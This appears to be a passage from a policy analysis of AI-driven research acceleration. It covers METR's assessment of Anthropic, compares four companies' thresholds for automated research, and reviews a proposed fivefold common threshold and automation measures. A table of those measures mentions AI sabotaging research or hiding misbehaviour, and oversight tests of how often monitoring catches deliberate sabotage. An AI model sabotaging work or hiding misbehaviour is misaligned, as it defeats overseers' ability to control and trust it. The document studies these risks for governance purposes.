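Even if all five steps are correct, AI's effect is smaller than the whole acceleration. A ratio of 1.9 is an extra 0.9 over the old rate. If AI caused 80% of the extra, other causes account for 0.18, and progress without AI would now be 1.18 times the old rate. AI then multiplies the rate by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The table repeats the calculation for other values of the total acceleration:

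| Total acceleration | Rate without AI, relative to the old rate | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.7 | 1.34 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.1 |

The calculation assumes that without AI the old rate would have continued or improved. If good ideas had been getting harder to find, the rate without AI would have fallen, and the factor attributed to AI would be larger.

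### Whether the acceleration will continue

METR looked for anything that would stop further progress in the next 12 months and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, chips for experiments or data. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outside readers can't judge which one was closest to being significant.

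METR therefore sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. It mentions evidence that some growth rates had recently increased again, and its estimate of roughly two may not fully reflect that increase. The factor due to AI should also grow if AI takes over more research tasks.

Anthropic's danger range begins at a thousandfold increase in effective scale within a year. The upper end of METR's range for October is three times the normal rate of progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase and index points track effective scale, that rate would bring a 729-fold (9³) increase in a year, which is close to the danger range. METR's central estimate of 1.9 times the normal rate would bring about a 65-fold increase, which is much further away.

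### The July models and the two versions of the August report

METR's companion review concerns an earlier date, 15 July. Anthropic's August report covered the models the company had then, which included Model 2 but not Models 3 and 4. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

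These judgements are compatible, because a company can cross an early-warning threshold while people still direct the research and progress is far from a thousandfold increase in a year. In May, METR had also agreed that the risk was low but criticised the evidence for it. Its criticism of the August report went further, because it thought the statement about the threshold might be wrong.

METR could compare the public and private versions of that report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets out the difference. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

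Brinsa also reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL quotes METR's broader verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and METR's later confidence interval for the benchmark trend runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Nobody could measure the rate precisely enough in July to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public version would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold, when the company thought it might be above.

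This resembles the problem with Anthropic's earlier staff surveys, which could clear a model by majority vote. If Anthropic thought there was even a 30% chance that the factor exceeded two, "not yet" was the more likely answer but a poor reason to wait, because preparing too early is far less harmful than missing the start of runaway progress.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold by October?

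Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She based this on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy. METR is more cautious in its published assessment. It says a crossing is plausible for the July models and estimates that the October rate was about twice the old one.

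The policy's wording is compatible with both views. Some of its conditions favour Cotra's. Anthropic has to find it plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and METR's estimate of 80% would easily satisfy that. The doubling also counts if Anthropic expects it but it hasn't happened yet. The ratio was 1.9 in October, with signs of further acceleration and no visible bottleneck, so Anthropic would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect a ratio of 2.

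Another condition, that progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, favours Anthropic. If causes other than AI have raised that expected rate to 1.18 times the old rate, progress would have to reach 2.36 times the old rate. If those causes keep providing 20% of the extra speed as progress accelerates, it would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate (third row of the table). That figure is within METR's range but well above its central estimate. The argument holds only if Anthropic's other sources of progress are not becoming less productive, because otherwise the expected rate would be lower.

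Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day METR published. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies him as the company's responsible scaling officer. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but thought the size of the effect was hard to measure. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood in relation to its policy and the new safety and security steps it was taking.

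The answer affects Anthropic's plans for security and logging, which the company has tied to the threshold. But Anthropic can start this work without settling the dispute, much as it published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 without first deciding that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

### Checking METR's conclusions from outside

METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Another group with the same access could therefore have reached a different conclusion without making an obvious mistake.

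Readers can see the AECI estimate and compare it with other indexes, which gives them some basis for judging how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The redactions leave them with much less information about the cause. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The redactions most affect the third step of the argument, which dismisses other lasting causes, because companies want to hide staff numbers, data sources and research breakthroughs from competitors.

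McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The second reason is a strong one for withholding technical methods but a weaker one for withholding facts such as whether the research staff grew faster after October 2025, which would help readers test the argument without helping competitors much.

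METR had less access for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review altogether but removed nothing from it. It removed far more from the assessment of acceleration, for which METR had seen far more material. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, since a review by an evaluator who saw nothing sensitive would contain nothing to redact.

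A second evaluator could read the full report under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agreed. More forcefully, Congress could subpoena Anthropic for the full report and related evidence, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested and Mowshowitz supports. Either option would test METR's reading without giving competitors the details.

Later models will provide another check. Anthropic's index should rise by about 8 points in six months at 15.5 points a year, and by about 15 at 1.9 times that rate. A difference of 7 points is large enough to show up in public benchmarks once Anthropic releases the models. If it keeps its best models for internal use, as it planned to do with Model 2, public scores will show any acceleration late or not at all.

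## Proposals for a common threshold across companies

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before put the company close to its own threshold. The same ratio would be far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level, and Amazon's threshold doesn't mention speed. If one company says it has crossed its threshold and another says it hasn't, outsiders can't tell which has automated more of its research.

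Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it. Any company could set a stricter threshold for itself. They worry that without a common minimum, companies with strict thresholds will come under pressure to match competitors whose thresholds are weaker or harder to check.

### What four companies require

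The table adds the levels in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and in Amazon's framework to those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Baseline | Duration | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | For the doubling: the rate expected without much AI help, and the fastest rate seen without it | No fixed minimum | Anthropic, which reports its finding in a Risk Report |
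| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | None given | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast | 2024, for the speed-up | "Several months", for the speed-up | As for High |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | A model has helped to speed up AI progress substantially | "Historical rates", with no years given | None given | Google's internal governance bodies |
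| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | None | None given | As for acceleration |
| Amazon | AI can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks | None | None given | Amazon's senior leadership |

Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only to a model that "has been used" to speed up development, so a very capable model that nobody has used this way yet can't reach it. The automation level has no such condition, but its phrase "any team" is ambiguous. If it means every team, the model must be able to do all of Google's research on AI capabilities. If it means at least one team, being able to replace a single small group would be enough.

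Google DeepMind can also use records of its own progress to judge whether a model has reached these levels. In other fields, it has to allow for outsiders who put more effort into drawing dangerous abilities out of a model than its evaluators did. It doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort than Google into AI research, so its own experience should be a good guide. If a model passes the early-warning threshold but Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable and the dangerous level still distant, the company may move the threshold instead of adding safeguards. That would be sensible after a false alarm, but outsiders would need to see the evidence to know that it was one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

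Amazon sets a very high threshold by requiring full automation of research, development and deployment. A model that did nearly everything while people chose the experiments would not meet it. If a model met the threshold, the evaluation team would report this to the head of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel, and senior leaders would have to approve the safeguards before release. Amazon's main commitment is not to deploy such a model publicly without safeguards, which fits research automation poorly because the danger can come from internal use.

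#### One model, four answers

In one hypothetical case, a model writes all of a company's code and runs its experiments, while people still decide what to study. After eight months, the company is progressing 2.5 times as fast as it ever did without AI, and other factors explain little of the change.

- Under Anthropic's policy, the model has crossed the threshold, because progress has more than doubled and AI is the main cause.
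- Under OpenAI's, it has almost certainly reached High but not Critical, since 2.5 is only half the required speed and people still direct the research.
- Under Google DeepMind's, it has probably reached the acceleration level, depending on what "substantially" means, but not the automation level.
- Under Amazon's, it has not crossed the threshold, because it hasn't replaced the researchers.

Now suppose that an update lets the model choose the research too, but running it costs three times as much as the staff it would replace. It can now also meet Anthropic's test for replacing staff, and Amazon's if the models it builds pose severe risks. It still doesn't meet Google DeepMind's automation level or a similar Microsoft threshold quoted by METR, because it costs too much. Microsoft's threshold requires full automation "at a fraction of human labor costs". With cheaper chips, the model could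 later meet both companies' thresholds without becoming more capable.

### Why research gets a different kind of threshold

For misuse, Anterola and colleagues want to base thresholds on expected harm, which they calculate for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the total harm with AI minus the total harm without it. In the team's illustrative figures for ransomware attacks on large companies, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year, half succeed, and each success costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. In the same example, a model like Claude Mythos Preview leads to 5,000 more attempts, of which 60% succeed, adding $12 billion. The inputs are rough, but researchers can improve them with crime statistics and tests on simulated networks. The team found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold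 for biological weapons.

Automated research has no comparable record of past attacks, and it could make several dangers worse at once by producing powerful models before anyone has prepared defences against them. Anterola and colleagues therefore look for a level of acceleration that the leading companies have already implicitly accepted as a threshold, rather than trying to calculate the harm. They propose that a model crosses this threshold if it causes progress to run at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months.

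The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's Critical level, and the three months from a comparison with Anthropic's threshold. If progress doubles for a year, a company makes 24 months of normal progress in 12 months, which is 12 months extra. At five times the normal pace, every month brings four extra months of progress. The two rules therefore allow the same extra progress when

(2 − 1) × 12 = (5 − 1) × *m*

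which gives *m* = 3. The result is the same whether capabilities grow linearly or exponentially, as long as both companies start from the same normal rate. Anterola and colleagues chose OpenAI's version as the minimum because a company would need more advanced models to reach it. They consider it compatible with Google DeepMind's acceleration level too, though mainly because Google DeepMind doesn't define "substantially".

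This derivation shows that the proposal fits the companies' existing wording, but it doesn't show that progress becomes dangerous at five times the normal pace. It also assumes that "several months" means three, and it uses April 2026 wording that Anthropic had already revised when the paper came out in July.

### Applying the formula

To measure acceleration, Anterola and colleagues use Epoch AI's capabilities index, partly because METR's time horizon was close to saturation by May 2026. They compare a company's newest frontier model with an earlier one from the same company, released at least three months before:

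rate of progress = (new score − earlier score) / time between the models

The company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times its baseline rate. The calculation requires scores for each company's successive models, the date each model became available (ideally inside the company), and a fixed baseline period. A moving baseline would rise as the company sped up. If a company's pace doubled every two years and its baseline was always the previous two years, the ratio would never get near five, however fast progress became.

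Anterola and colleagues tried this on Mythos Preview, using scores they read from Anthropic's system card:

| | Earlier model | Later model | Time between | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Claude 3 Opus, 122 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 138 | 357 days | 16.4 |
| New rate | Claude Opus 4.5, 145 | Claude Mythos Preview, 161 | 134 days | 43.6 |

The ratio is 2.7, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. Crossing it would have required a score of about 175, a gain of 30 points instead of 16.

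The result is sensitive to small differences in scores. Measured from Claude Opus 4.6, only two months earlier, Mythos Preview's ratio was 3.3 by the team's reading of the scores, whereas Anthropic's own figure was 4.28. Most of that difference comes from about two points on the index. Both ratios are below the threshold of five, but a difference this large could affect the result for a model close to it.

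The choice of baseline could matter even more. The proposal allows either 2018–2024, as in Anthropic's earlier policy, or 2024 alone, as in OpenAI's. The example's baseline matches neither exactly because it runs into February 2025. If progress in 2018–2024 was half as fast as in the example's baseline, using that longer period would give Mythos Preview a ratio of 5.3, and the model would have crossed the threshold.

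METR's ratio of 1.9 is also far below five, but at that pace a company gains 0.9 months of extra progress every month, or 12 extra months in a little over 13 months. METR's period of faster progress began in October 2025, so Anthropic would have reached that total around November 2026. By the argument used to derive the threshold, this is as much extra progress as three months at five times the normal pace, yet a ratio of 1.9 would not trigger a warning under the formula.

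### A late signal that companies could avoid

A company could enter the range that Anthropic considers most dangerous without crossing the proposed threshold. At four times the normal pace of progress, effective scale would grow 6,561-fold in a year (9⁴) instead of ninefold, well past the thousandfold increase at which that range begins.

Even a company that crosses the threshold would find out late. Anterola and colleagues point out that the measured gain happened before the newest model was available to help with research, so later progress may be faster. They see this as a reason for every company to accept the threshold as a minimum. That is reasonable, but it also means the threshold can't replace an early-warning one.

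A company could also avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release. Suppose a model gains 30 points in 134 days, just enough to reach the threshold. If the company waits another 46 days, the same gain counts as only 3.7 times the baseline. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may need to check capabilities earlier to prevent this. Dating models by when staff first used them would also help, but companies don't always publish those dates.

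A different problem is that the line is lower for companies that have been progressing slowly. A company whose index had been rising by 6 points a year would cross it at 30 points a year, perhaps by copying methods that its competitors had published. A company with a baseline of 16 points a year could progress more than twice as fast and stay below its own line. A single baseline for the whole industry, which the paper mentions as an alternative, would hold both companies to the same line.

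The threshold still has advantages. Anyone with the scores and dates can do the calculation, so a company can't change the result by rewording its policy. False alarms should also be rare. With a baseline of 16 points a year, three months at five times the pace would add 16 points more than the baseline, while three months at double the pace would add only 4 more. A common minimum could also protect cautious companies from being undercut. Google DeepMind writes that its safeguards will reduce risk for society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

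A common way of measuring the ratio may be more useful than a common threshold. If every company published its ratio using the same index, baseline and dating rule, outsiders could check it against a threshold of two, three or five. Regulators could then require outside reviews at a ratio of two and stronger safeguards at a higher one. The main risk of agreeing only on a threshold of five is that a company with a stricter one, such as Anthropic, might relax it to match.

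### Evidence about the cause

The proposed wording covers only acceleration caused by a model, but the formula measures acceleration from any cause. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research benchmarks are also rising faster, and whether a company has sharply increased its computing power. They add that faster progress may call for more safeguards whatever caused it, because defenders have less time to prepare. This is a good reason to act on the ratio before the cause is known. But the cause affects what happens next, since progress that comes from models getting better at AI research could speed up further progress.

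Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that would help to fill this gap and show whether people still understand and control the research. They also rate how commercially or otherwise sensitive each one is. These are the main ones that go beyond testing models:

| Measure | What the company records | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Time that AI saves on each kind of task | Low |
| Staff time | How researchers divide their week, including time spent directing and checking AI | Low to moderate |
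| Oversight tests | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that monitoring catches | Low to moderate |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | Moderate |
| Defects | Share of AI-made work with faults, by how closely people reviewed it | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Real cases of AI sabotaging research or hiding misbehaviour | Moderate to high |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers on each team | Moderate to high |
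| Permissions | Actions that AI may take without human approval | Moderate to high |
| Major decisions | AI's role in choices such as launching a training run | High |
| Computing use | Division of computing power between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | High |

Companies could publish several of these measures without revealing research secrets. A company could publish survey results, broad categories of staff time, and the overall share of sabotage attempts it catches, while keeping successful attack methods confidential. It could summarise permissions in a sentence, such as by stating that AI can't change production code on its own. The capital share shows how a company divides its budget but not which techniques it uses. For more sensitive measures, such as computing use and subversion incidents, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments,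 with perhaps only industry-wide totals made public.

Some of the measures would reveal dangers that a threshold based on speed would miss. Suppose serious faults appear in 2% of the AI-written code that people review and 6% of the code they don't. If the unreviewed share rises from 10% to 60%, the overall fault rate rises from 2.4% to 4.4%, even if AI progress stays at its normal pace. Comparing surveys from safety teams with those from other teams could also show whether AI is speeding up capabilities work more than safeguards work.

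No single measure would establish the cause of an acceleration. A rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers or that the company is paying for larger training runs. Records of computing use would help distinguish the two, because they would show whether the extra spending went to AI agents doing research. These records are among the information companies most want to keep secret, but an auditor could examine them in confidence, as METR did with similar records at Anthropic.

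Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures detect automation only after it has happened. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Progress may also not rise in proportion to automation. If AI does everything except choose the direction of research, the speed at which people make that choice may still limit progress. Automating this last task could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the measures. The paper doesn't suggest danger levels for any of the measures, so a company couldn't yet use them as thresholds.

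### What the law requires

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define their own measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. The passages METR quotes from the code list self-improvement and self-replication among the possible sources of a loss of human control.

California's Senate Bill 53 also leaves the choice to large developers, who must follow the frameworks they publish. According to Chan and colleagues, these frameworks must also cover catastrophic risks from using models internally. But the law defines a catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Faster AI progress in general doesn't fit that definition well, even if it makes such incidents more likely. According to Anterola and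 colleagues, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to mitigate catastrophic risks defined by the same figures.

Of these rules, the EU code's requirement that levels be measurable is closest to the proposed common threshold. Google DeepMind's criterion of "substantially accelerating from historical rates" would be hard to measure without a number and a baseline period. A threshold of five times a fixed trend for three months would be much easier to measure, and according to the published figures, no company has reached it.
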